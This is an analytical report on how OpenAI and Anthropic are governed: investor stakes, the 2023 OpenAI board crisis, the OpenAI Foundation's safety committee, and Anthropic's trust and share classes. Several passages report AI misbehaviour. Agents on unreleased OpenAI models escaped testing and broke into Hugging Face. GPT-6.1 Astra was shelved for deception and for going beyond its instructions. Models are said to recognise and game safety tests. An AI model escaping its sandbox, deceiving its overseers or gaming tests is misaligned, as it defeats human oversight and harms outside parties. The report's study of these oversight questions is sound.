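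*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, an unsigned 2025 article in the Harvard Law Review, argues that such holdings push labs towards profit. The term "amoral drift" comes from Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used it for the way market pressure makes companies abandon social commitments and were mostly worried about shareholders. The article contends that OpenAI and Anthropic protected themselves from ordinary shareholders but gave large stakes to "superstakeholders", the staff and suppliers they cannot do without.

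Employees at other companies have reason to resist a single-minded pursuit of profit, because it can lead to lower wages and layoffs. Top AI researchers have little to fear from either, since competitors would quickly hire them. They can also cripple a lab by leaving, which an ordinary shareholder can't do. The article's main evidence is the revolt at OpenAI in 2023, when most of the staff threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman. Some outside investors were considering valuing their OpenAI stakes at zero, and a planned sale of employees' stock was at risk. But staff who were simply loyal to Altman, or thought the board had behaved badly, would have made the same threat, so the episode shows that employees had power but is weaker evidence about their motives.

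Staff have also used that power to press for safety. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI researchers and other employees say they helped shift the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. At Anthropic, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and publicly attacked the company's safety practices, and several colleagues who stayed endorsed his concerns.

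These cases are good evidence that equity doesn't stop all staff from speaking out. OpenAI attributes its change of policy to how quickly its technology is advancing, so it's unclear how much staff influenced it. Supporting a transparency law also costs employees much less than a six-month delay to a new model might. A better test would be a case where staff demanded a delay that they expected to lower the value of their shares.

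Wealth may also make protest easier. An employee who has already sold $40 million of stock can afford to lose a job, while a recent hire with mostly unvested stock cannot. Curi notes that top researchers have used their bargaining power to get favourable vesting schedules. Faster vesting makes forfeiture a weaker punishment, but it also makes it easier for staff to resign over a risky release. A lab that made researchers wait much longer for their pay would probably lose some of them to competitors.

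### Does any lab pay for safety?

There is no well-known case of an AI lab tying its executives' pay to the results of safety tests. *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Anthropic awarded Dario and Daniela Amodei about 2.9 million restricted stock units each in February and July 2026. The units vest quarterly after Anthropic's stock market listing for as long as the two stay at the company. *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year* (Stanciuc, 2026) also describes conditions based on staying and on the listing, neither of which concerns safety. The OpenAI Foundation's right to receive more OpenAI shares depends on the company's value, not its safety record.

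Adding a safety condition to the Amodeis' new units would have little effect. At the offering price, each sibling's units were worth about $244 million. But each co-founder already holds at least 231 million shares, worth more than $19 billion, so the new units add only about 1.3%. Even after giving away 80% of those shares, as the founders have pledged, each would keep nearly $4 billion. Safety conditions would have more effect if they were attached to founders' stock when the founders first receive it.

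Boards can attach unusual conditions to stock. Gerut reports that one of Elon Musk's stock awards at SpaceX depends partly on establishing a human colony on Mars. Rijo reports that Anthropic staff lose a new class of voting stock if they go to work for a competitor. A company that can check where its former staff work could also check whether an executive released a model before the required tests.

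Microsoft is a closer precedent. Chinese hackers broke into American officials' email accounts through its systems in 2023, and a government review board blamed a series of avoidable errors by the company. Starting in its 2025 financial year, Microsoft based a third of the individual-performance part of senior executives' cash bonuses on cybersecurity. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, also asked for a smaller bonus for 2024 and received about $5 million instead of about $10 million. His total pay still rose to $79 million, mostly because of stock awards. The bonus showed staff what the board cared about, but it was a small part of what Nadella could earn.

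### Investment in stages

Investors can also set conditions by paying a company in stages as it reaches agreed milestones. *AMD is investing $5 billion in Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that AMD would invest up to $5 billion and supply chips for data centres using two gigawatts of power. AMD was to pay the money as Anthropic received the chips and put them to use. The first gigawatt was due to ship in the first half of 2027.

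AMD paid half of the money much sooner, by buying $2.5 billion of shares in the private sale that accompanied Anthropic's listing in November 2026. Zinner explains that this counts towards the original commitment, so the first $2.5 billion that Anthropic unlocks through milestones will bring in no new cash. Google also paid $10 billion early. The two payments turned $12.5 billion of conditional funding into money that Anthropic could spend at once. A safety-minded investor that did the same to get into a popular share sale would give up its leverage.

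A safety milestone would need a criterion that both sides can check. They can easily count chips, but they would argue over whether a model is safe. A score on a safety test is clearer, though a lab can train a model to pass, and models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test. It might be better to specify what the lab must do. For instance, an outside team might get 60 days with the finished model before release, and the lab would have to fix every problem the team rated as serious.

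Someone independent would have to judge the result, because the lab wants the money and an investor who regrets the deal may want an excuse not to pay. A milestone that counted accidents would also depend on the lab's honesty. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, observes that labs alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. The contract would therefore have to give the judge access to the lab's records. The judge should also earn the same fee whatever the verdict.

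The lab must also still want the money. As with a fund that pays a lab to delay a model, only the amount above the market price gives Anthropic a reason to comply. Even a $100 million premium would probably have little effect, because Anthropic takes in that much revenue in about 13 hours at its third-quarter rate.

Milestones would have more influence at a young lab that needs its next payment to survive. Fried and Reiter cite Weiss's warning that venture capitalists can also use staged funding to push a lab to give safety less priority. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* adds that these investors often hope for one or two huge successes among many failures, which gives them a reason to favour risky strategies.

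Withholding money from a struggling lab could also make it more dangerous. If the lab failed a safety test and lost its next payment, it might cut its safety team or rush out a product to raise cash. The investor could reduce that risk by paying separately to fix the problems and letting the lab retake the test.

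## What power does the OpenAI Foundation hold over safety decisions?

The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI's for-profit company, and a committee of the Foundation's board can halt a model's release. No other safety-minded owner of a leading lab is known to have such direct power over releases. But the same nonprofit, under an earlier name, had full control in November 2023, when its directors dismissed OpenAI's chief executive and had to take him back within five days.

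### Investors under a nonprofit

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit whose directors choose their own successors. According to Fried and Reiter, the directors soon decided that donations would not pay for their plans. In 2019, they moved OpenAI's staff and business into a for-profit subsidiary to take a $1 billion investment from Microsoft.

The nonprofit's directors ran the subsidiary and apparently owed its investors no duty to make money. Every investor received a written warning that it would be wise to view the investment "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft later committed up to $13 billion and held 49% of the operating company's equity, but had no board seat. The nonprofit, employees and other investors shared the remaining 51%.

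The nonprofit would receive any profit above the caps on investors' and staff's returns. Under the 100-fold cap, for example, an early investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion.

### Five days in November 2023

The board had six members in November 2023. Altman was the chief executive, Brockman was the chair and Ilya Sutskever was the chief scientist. The other three were Helen Toner, Adam D'Angelo, who had been an executive at Facebook, and Tasha McCauley, who worked at the research organisation RAND.

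On Friday, November 17, the board told Altman in a video call that he was no longer chief executive or a director. It put the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, in charge, and Brockman resigned in protest. Microsoft heard the news only moments before the public did. It promised to work with the new leadership but privately pressed for Altman's return, as did the venture capital firm Thrive Capital and other investors.

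Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". One director answered that "the destruction of the company could be consistent with the board's mission". The director was probably right about the law, given the terms investors had accepted.

On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, and told staff that removing Altman was the only way to defend the mission. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman, along with colleagues, to run a new research team. By Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless Altman returned and the board resigned. Murati signed it, as did Sutskever, who had helped remove Altman and now said he regretted doing so.

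The board gave in on November 22 and reinstated Altman as chief executive. Every director except D'Angelo left, and two new ones joined. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. Altman rejoined the board the following March.

### Why the directors gave way

Nobody had the legal power to overrule the directors, but they faced the informal control that Weiss warns about. The directors could have let the staff leave and kept the nonprofit's rights intact. But Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to its technology. If nine-tenths of the staff had moved there, they could have gone on building similar models at a company with no safety-minded board, and the directors would have controlled very little.

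The directors' public explanation was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it hard for them to do their job. Toner later said that they had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had given them inaccurate information about safety processes. She and McCauley wrote in The Economist in May 2024 that AI companies could not be trusted to govern themselves. According to Gioino, former directors testified in Musk's lawsuit in 2026 that Altman had misled them.

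Critics focus more on the outcome, which Fried and Reiter describe as "double trouble". Fried told Gioino that he did not think the directors were bad people, but that their attempt to make OpenAI safer seemed to have made it less safe.

The dispute may not have been about safety. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for the new board and concluded in March 2024 that it came from a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, and the new board had an interest in ending the dispute. But if WilmerHale was right, the revolt is weaker evidence about how staff would react to a safety decision. The directors had asked staff to accept the loss of a popular leader with hardly any explanation. Staff might object much less if a board held back one model and showed them the model's test results.

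### SoftBank's condition and the states' response

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation without a profit cap. The nonprofit would keep a large stake but lose control. Fried and Reiter think the Japanese investment group SoftBank was part of the reason, because it had made new funding conditional on ending the capped structure. Under an agreement announced in 2025, SoftBank could cut a planned investment of up to $40 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of that year.

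Opponents appealed to the attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it operates. Weiss describes an open letter, *Not for Private Gain*, whose signatories included three Nobel laureates. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control but still removed the cap. It completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation.

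| | 2019 structure | 2025 structure |
|---|---|---|
| Investors' returns | Capped | Uncapped |
| Nonprofit's claim on profits | Everything above the caps | 26% of the shares at closing, and a warrant for more |
| Microsoft's stake | 49% of the operating company | About 27% at closing |
| Who chooses the directors | The nonprofit's board ran the company itself | The foundation appoints all of them |
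| Directors' duty on safety | The mission | The mission |
| Directors' duty on other matters | The mission | A balance between the mission, shareholders and others affected |

SoftBank used its investment to get the change that mattered most to its returns, but the nonprofit kept control. In 2023 the directors had faced the investors and staff alone, and the staff could leave for Microsoft. In 2025 OpenAI also needed the consent of two public officials, who did not depend on its success.

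### What the foundation can block

The foundation's control comes from special shares called Class N. While it holds even one of them, it has most of the votes in director elections, so it could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the board, like owner C in the imaginary lab. It can also remove directors. The other shareholders can remove up to a third of the board in any 12-month period if two-thirds of their votes support it. But the foundation can fill the empty seats with whomever it likes, so Fried and Reiter think the other shareholders' removal power has little effect.

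The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lists six steps that the company cannot take without the foundation's written consent. Three are changing its public benefit, changing its governance guidelines, and selling the business or other material assets. The other three consent requirements protect the foundation's own position. They apply to issuing more Class N shares, creating most kinds of new stock that would vote on directors, and changing the charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder.

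The Safety and Security Committee of the foundation's board holds the power over models, which none of the six steps concerns. The committee can demand safeguards and can halt a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. The company also had to sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company but can attend all its board meetings and, unlike Owner C, has a right to the information its directors regularly get.

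OpenAI's charter also requires the company's own directors to "solely consider the Mission" on safety and security issues. The Mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people across most tasks) benefits all of humanity. On these issues, directors may not consider shareholders' returns, and they cannot be liable for following this rule. The charter thus requires them to favour safety over profit, which an ordinary public benefit corporation only permits. WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization* lists this priority first among the Delaware attorney general's three aims.

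The Foundation's power depends largely on what counts as a safety and security issue. Not For Private Gain, the coalition behind the open letter, points out that the attorneys general included everything the committee does. That doesn't settle which decisions the company has to bring to the committee. The contract might, but OpenAI has not published it. The memorandum mentions halting releases but not halting training. The approval right may be broad enough to cover a training run, but outsiders can't tell.

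### A warrant that pays after a tenfold rise

OpenAI's *Our structure* valued the foundation's 26% stake at about $130 billion when the restructuring closed. OpenAI raised another $122 billion in March 2026. Not For Private Gain (2026) estimates that if all of that money bought new shares, the foundation's stake has fallen to 22.3%, worth about $190 billion.

The foundation also holds a warrant, which is a right to receive more shares. The foundation gets these shares if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, and it gets more of them the further the price is above that level. OpenAI has not published the formula.

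A payout like this can make a gamble more attractive. Suppose a company worth $500 billion never issues another share, and the warrant is worth 5% of any value above ten times that starting amount. One strategy is certain to multiply the company's value by nine. Another has an even chance of multiplying it by 18 or reducing it to zero.

| Average value to the foundation | Safe strategy | Gamble |
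|---|---|---|
| 26% stake | $1.17 trillion | $1.17 trillion |
| Warrant | nothing | $100 billion |

The effect on any one release is probably small. A delay of a few months in 2026 would hardly change the share price in 2040, unless it made OpenAI lose its place among the leading labs. The directors would not receive the money themselves. The nonprofit also had a strong financial interest in enormous profits under the 2019 structure, because it would have received everything above the caps.

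Despite the rule against considering returns, a director could count the profit from a risky release as part of the mission. The foundation spends its money on causes such as curing diseases, and a director could sincerely believe that another $100 billion for medical research would help humanity. A clear rule that the foundation's own income does not count in safety decisions would prevent this.

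### Nine people on both boards

Nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The other two are Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. The states had given OpenAI a year to find a second director who would serve only the foundation. The critical review *OpenAI Report Card* notes that Christiano's appointment met the deadline with about six weeks to spare.

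OpenAI says the overlap between the foundation's board and the company's board avoids "fragmented governance". The nine directors who sit on both boards hear about the company's plans early. But if the company's board approved a dangerous release, the foundation could replace that board only if some of the nine turned against a decision they had just helped make. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the foundation's directors as largely deferring to Altman, who is one of the nine.

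Some directors also do business with OpenAI. Before Christiano joined, Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten directors as having commercial ties to the company or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. David Vélez and Robin Vince, two bankers who joined in July 2026, run companies that are OpenAI customers. Altman has more than $2 billion invested in companies that have dealt with OpenAI, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

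The safety committee is more independent than the full board, because neither Kolter nor Christiano is a director of the company. But when OpenAI announced the committee's membership in September 2024, the other three members were D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman, who all sit on both boards. If those three are still members, they can outvote Kolter and Christiano.

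### Who could enforce the duties?

The attorneys general are the most likely to act. California can take a dispute over the memorandum to a court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's consent. Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. But the memorandum sets no penalties, and the state relies on OpenAI for much of its information. Both attorneys general are elected, and Hershey's abandoned sale showed that an official's politics can affect how a charity uses its power.

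Shareholders in an unlisted public benefit corporation need 2% of the shares to sue over the balancing duty, a stake worth about $17 billion at OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion. Few investors with a stake that large would sue a company for putting profit first. The foundation has enough shares, but its directors would have to approve the lawsuit, and most of them sit on the board it would be suing. Musk, who helped fund OpenAI in its early years, brought a different kind of suit over its move away from its nonprofit origins and lost before a jury in May 2026.

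### What the committee has done

The best evidence that the committee uses its powers comes from Kolter's testimony in Musk's case. He recalled "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". At other times, the committee's questions and requests for data had delayed a release. He said nobody had resisted when the committee used its authority.

He was under oath, so this is stronger evidence than a company statement. But the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. Some of the delays may also predate the restructuring, since the committee already had its powers in September 2024. Still, the contrast with 2023 is encouraging. The committee may find its narrower power easier to use, because delaying one model puts the staff's stock at far less risk than dismissing Altman did and is far less likely to provoke staff who are loyal to him.

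A harder test came in the summer of 2026, when AI agents running on OpenAI's unreleased models escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain pieced together the earlier warnings. Staff had noticed agents exchanging messages as early as May. On June 27 they linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI patched it and restarted its tests three days later. OpenAI learned that its models were responsible only after Hugging Face reported the break-in.

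Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard any of these warnings. The decisions came during testing, long before a release, so the power to halt releases would not have helped. OpenAI has since assigned the committee to oversee its investigation, and *OpenAI Report Card* reports that California's attorney general is investigating too.

The committee may also lack the staff to follow such events. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Under the memorandum, the company must supply the foundation with the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the foundation makes the final decision if they disagree. If the committee has too few staff, that may be because the foundation has not asked for more. Taylor, the foundation's chair, testified that the company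 is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the foundation a "grantmaking organization", which suggests that Taylor does not see oversight as the foundation's main job.

Christiano's arrival could change that. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he warned of a "meaningful risk" that AI could very soon cause a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on course to reduce that risk enough, and he joined the committee to help it do so.

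### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra?

On September 28, 2026, 19 days after Christiano joined, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that observers expected the model to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help.

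Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision by saying that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Stanciuc (2026) also mentions poor results on honesty in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*.

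No widely reported account credits the foundation or its committee with the decision. The public evidence suggests that it was made by the company's staff and managers, who ran the tests and explained the result. The committee may have asked for the delay in private, as it had done before. Managers may also have stopped the release because they expected the committee to veto it, in which case the veto power mattered without being used. Christiano's recent arrival is weak evidence for either possibility, because OpenAI was already under heavy pressure after the attack on Hugging Face.

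The decision shows that OpenAI will give up a planned release because of safety tests, but it hardly tested the duty to ignore profit. Customers don't want a model that deceives them and ignores their instructions, so even a company that cared only about money might have held it back. A better test would be a model that served its users well but endangered everyone else.

OpenAI could settle what role the committee plays by publishing the committee's decisions. The memorandum requires the company to report publicly at least once a year on its progress towards the mission. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to list in these reports every time the committee delayed a model or required new safeguards.

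### OpenAI's plans to list

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told employees in August 2026 that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner. It was still unlisted in early December. Not For Private Gain knew of no changes to the company's charter between the restructuring and September.

Listing OpenAI's shares would cut the stake needed to sue over the balancing duty to $2 million. It would also test whether investors will pay full price for shares in a company whose safety committee can halt a profitable release. Fried told Gioino that if the structure made it hard to list at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to change the terms. The foundation would have to give California at least 21 days' notice before agreeing to weaken its Class N rights in any important way.

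## How does Anthropic divide money, votes and board seats?

In November 2026, Anthropic sold shares to the public while keeping a mission guardian that its investors had not appointed, a move OpenAI is also planning. This guardian, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), chooses four of the company's seven directors, and the co-founders decide most other shareholder votes.

### Five classes of share

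The table combines the terms in Anthropic's S-1 filing with Lichtenberg's account of how long each class lasts.

| Class | Holder | Economic rights | Votes | When it ends or changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | Full | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | No end date |
| N | Amazon, Google, other business partners and the Public Benefit Fund | Same as Class A | None, except where the law requires one | Generally becomes Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer |
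| T (one share) | The LTBT | None | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No end date |
| F (one share) | A company owned by seven co-founders | None | 50.1% of the general vote, which fills the other three seats | Ends once fewer than three founders have belonged to that company for 90 days |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Certain limited matters | Staff lose theirs if they join a competitor |

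The founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, which raises their combined vote several points above 50.1%. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) notes that the company warned Class A buyers they cannot swing an election "regardless of how they vote". Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, does not belong to the founders' company and has no part in its vote.

Class E is the least clear share class. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that employees' votes would break ties on some corporate issues. After the filing, Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) described them as votes on "specified protections". One of those protections is probably the trust that guards Anthropic's mission, because Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 that the founders and employees together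 can overrule it. If he is right, employees have a say in whether the trust survives.

### $70 billion and no vote

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would put 5% of its stock into a Public Benefit Fund. The fund can give money to nonprofits or support the company's mission in other ways, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article.

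The fund holds 846.8 million Class N shares, worth about $70 billion, which cannot elect any directors. The trust holds one share, which elects most of the board but will never pay a dividend. A safety-minded owner would much prefer the fund's shares to pay for research, but would need the trust's share to stop a release.

The fund could not easily turn its money into influence. An outsider who bought its entire holding, and gained votes by doing so, would probably have less than 5% of the general vote. The fund itself may not be able to vote in the separate votes that Delaware law gives to Class N holders, because Delaware bars a company from voting its own shares through a subsidiary it controls. Whether this rule applies depends on how Anthropic has organised the fund.

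A 10% rise in the share price would make the fund about $7 billion richer, so its managers might come to favour profitable releases. One advantage of the fund having no vote is that they can't act on this by choosing directors, whereas the OpenAI Foundation can.

The founders have also separated their own money from their votes. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which at the offering price is worth about $16 billion per founder and $112 billion for all seven. A founder who kept the pledge would gain roughly $400 million from a 10% rise in the share price, instead of $2 billion.

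Bebchuk and Kastiel object to founders keeping control with little stock. That objection applies here, but at a lab the same arrangement also reduces what a founder gains from a reckless decision. This effect depends on when the founders donate, and they can choose the timing.

### Who chooses the seven directors?

Before the listing, common shareholders elected two directors, holders of voting preferred stock elected one and the trust elected four, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a reading of the September 2026 charter by the LessWrong user loops (2026). The common shareholders' directors were Dario and Daniela Amodei, and the preferred shareholders' director was the venture capitalist Yasmin Razavi. The general vote now fills all three shareholder seats. Because the founders have a majority of that vote, the investors can no longer fill a seat without the founders' support.

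Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis, held three of the trust's four seats. The fourth was still empty in early October, after software executive Jay Kreps resigned in May.

The trust left one of its board seats empty for five months, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the September charter, the chief executive broke ties, so in a dispute over a risky model, the trust's directors could have voted together and still lost to the Amodeis and Razavi. The trust had the right to a majority and could have prevented this by appointing a fourth director.

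Zinner reports that one of the trust's four seats requires an additional approval. How much this weakens the trust depends on who gives that approval. If the founders could refuse every candidate for the seat, the trust would freely choose only three of the seven directors. The founders could then keep the seat empty and, if the old tie-break still applies, win tied votes through Dario Amodei. If the trust's other appointees gave the approval, the requirement would hardly matter.

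Because a single holder, the trust, elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some rules on independent directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that oversees nominations and governance. The trust must notify the same committee before it appoints a new trustee. This requirement doesn't give the committee a veto, but it gives Amodei, a founder, the chance to object early to someone who would help choose most of the board.

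### When the founders disagree

The founders' company decides how to vote by a majority of its members, so any four of the seven can cast the whole 50.1%. If there is no majority, the Class F share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes.

Suppose Anthropic's shareholders vote on a proposal to publish every outside review of its models, and 60% of Class A votes are in favour. If four founders oppose it, the proposal gets only 60% of Class A's 49.9% of the vote, or about 30% of the total, and fails. If three founders support it, three oppose it and one abstains, the Class F votes split 60 to 40 like the Class A votes, and the proposal passes with 60% of the total.

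Public shareholders therefore have real power only when the founders are deadlocked. With seven members, the founders can deadlock on a yes-or-no question only if someone abstains or leaves. A deadlock is more likely when several candidates run for the board. An owner of Class A shares who wanted to influence Anthropic might do better to persuade one undecided founder than to win over thousands of other shareholders.

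A deadlock wouldn't affect the trust's four seats, which the general vote never fills.

### Can shareholders end the trust?

Anthropic's shareholders have always had some form of investor override, a supermajority vote that can end the trust's powers. When Anthropic announced the trust in September 2023, it said that large enough majorities of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and that the required majorities would grow as the trust gained board seats. Anthropic presented the override as a safeguard for an untested design, but did not publish how large the majorities had to be.

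In May 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran a website grading AI companies on safety, argued that the trust might therefore be powerless. If the threshold was low, investors could abolish the trust as soon as it cost them money, and nobody outside the company could check what the threshold was. Other critics worried about the large stakes that Amazon and Google were building.

Stein-Perlman then obtained Anthropic's charter from the state of Delaware and published its terms on the trust. Until November 2025, holders of 75% of the voting power could change the arrangement, not counting non-voting preferred stock or the trust's own shares. A second route required majorities of particular groups, including the founders. These terms resolved the worry about Amazon and Google, at least while their shares had no votes, but the complaint about secrecy still stood because the agreement that governs the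 trust remained private.

The lawyers who designed the trust wrote that the company, and large shareholders who had held their stock for long enough, could "enforce" it. This is probably because a purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could sue if the trustees ignored its purpose, so somebody else needs the right to sue. The clause had alarmed critics, and some readers took it for a hidden way to overrule the trustees. Shareholders could still use such a right to harass trustees who put safety first.

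The Financial Times later gave the threshold as 85%, which fits Anthropic's statement that the required majority would rise. But in October 2026 loops found no shareholder override in the September charter. The charter let the trust's share become an ordinary one only if both the trust and supermajorities of several share classes agreed. loops inferred that the override was in the trust agreement.

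The listing changed the charter again and created Class F, so the 85% rule may no longer apply. If it does, and if the founders' share counts, the founders need a fraction *a* of the Class A votes such that:

**50.1% + 49.9% × a ≥ 85%**

The answer is about 70%. The table shows how much depends on the founders' share and the threshold.

| Rule | Founders' share | Class A votes needed to end the trust |
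|---|---|---|
| 85% | Counts, and supports ending the trust | 70% |
| 85% | Counts, and opposes it | Impossible |
| 85% | Does not count | 85% |
| The earlier 75% | Counts, and supports ending the trust | 50% |

Neither the public nor the founders could end the trust alone. Even if the public voted every Class A share to end it, that would be only 49.9% of the votes, far below the required 85%. If the founders also voted to end it, holders of just over 30% of Class A could save the trust by voting against. If the threshold is a percentage of all existing votes rather than of votes cast, shares that aren't voted would also count against ending the trust, and many small investors don't vote.

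Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1 suggests a different rule. He concluded that the founders can overrule the trust with the employees' help, and did not mention other shareholders. This is hard to reconcile with an 85% rule because, judging from their reported holdings, the founders and employees together own between a third and a little over half of the Class A stock, and they would need 70%. His conclusion would make more sense if Class E gave employees a separate vote on the trust, which the founders could combine with their own.

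That rule would stop investors who wanted faster releases from abolishing the trust, which Stein-Perlman originally feared they could do. But the founders and staff, whose work the trust is supposed to oversee, could abolish it. If the trust's directors tried to dismiss Dario Amodei, as OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the founders might be able to turn a staff revolt into a legal vote to end the trust. Employees with an average of $44 million in stock would have a financial reason to support them.

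There is a reasonable case for giving founders and staff this power. They know the technology better than outside investors do, and many of them joined Anthropic because of its safety mission. They could also stop a trust that had fallen under the influence of a government or a competitor. But the power would protect the public only if the founders were more careful about risk than the trustees.

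An override would also take time. If it needed a shareholder meeting, the trust's directors would probably stay in charge for several weeks. They could halt a release in an afternoon, though the founders could restart it after the vote. The delay would be useful if it let outside experts examine the model or gave regulators a reason to step in.

### Has the trust changed any risk decisions?

The trust's clearest achievement is appointing directors, but it did so slowly. TIME reported in May 2024 that the trust would have chosen three of Anthropic's five directors by that November. The trust appointed Kreps in May 2024 but didn't add Hastings until a year later. Liddell joined in February 2026. Anthropic did not say in its announcement who had chosen him, but loops worked out by elimination that it was the trust. Narasimhan followed in April, giving directors chosen by the trust a majority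 for the first time, which lasted until Kreps left in May.

All four directors came from business or government rather than AI safety research. That may be sensible for a board that supervises a company worth more than a trillion dollars. Narasimhan runs a drug company, which must prove its products are safe before selling them. KSL reports that he and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, so the trust appointed both members of the committee closest to Anthropic's risk decisions.

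It is much less clear what those directors have done with their seats. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding security flaws, to selected organisations. The trust reportedly advised on the decision. If it had recommended a limited release while managers wanted a wide one, that would be the best evidence so far that it affects risk decisions. But managers had good reasons of their own for caution, because customers and governments would have blamed Anthropic for any attacks. Even good advice from the trust would have had little effect if managers already planned to limit the release.

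Anthropic's safety policy change in February 2026 was a harder test. Earlier versions had committed the company to hold back models that became too dangerous for its safeguards, whatever its competitors did. The new version turned some safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and chief science officer of Anthropic, told TIME that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead".

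The trust should have known about this in advance, because the previous policy required the board to approve changes and consult the trust. Nobody has publicly reported what the trustees advised. They may have objected and lost, or agreed with Kaplan. There was a respectable case for agreeing. The research organisation GovAI largely accepted that a lab which pauses alone could leave the lead to less careful developers, and found that Anthropic had not lowered any of its existing protections. It also warned that many companies had modelled their policies on Anthropic's.

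If the trustees did agree, they may have judged the matter independently. But trustees who share the founders' opinions will rarely stop them, however much legal power the trust has. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and trustees have chosen their successors since, so they probably share some of the founders' outlook. Only a public disagreement, or the release of the trust's written advice, would show whether the trustees are persuaded by the founders' arguments or simply defer to them.

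Besides its powers over risk reports, the trust had a right under the September charter to be told before Anthropic transferred a sufficiently capable model to someone else, or before most of Anthropic's shares changed hands. This right does not cover ordinary training runs or releases.

Bilanz says the trust can block important decisions, while Popular AI reports that the S-1 states that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Both can be accurate if the trust can veto a few changes to its own position but must otherwise work through the directors it elects.

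Anthropic may face a larger decision about whether to build AI that helps to build its own successors. Mowshowitz identifies such AI as the core of the business plan in the S-1. Anthropic expects to lose to its competitors without it, and does not intend to slow down alone. Whether to build it is about as serious a risk decision as a lab can make, but it is a question of strategy, which the trustees do not set. If they thought the plan too dangerous, their only strong means of stopping it would be to change the board.

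### The people who choose the directors

The trust has places for five trustees and had four at the time of the listing. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, and Ben Bernanke chaired the US Federal Reserve. The Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026).

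Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety, and the backgrounds of its four current trustees support him. Anthropic describes the trust as having expertise in AI safety, but none of the four built a career in it. One of the original five trustees, Paul Christiano, did, but he left in 2024 and now sits on the committee that can halt OpenAI's releases.

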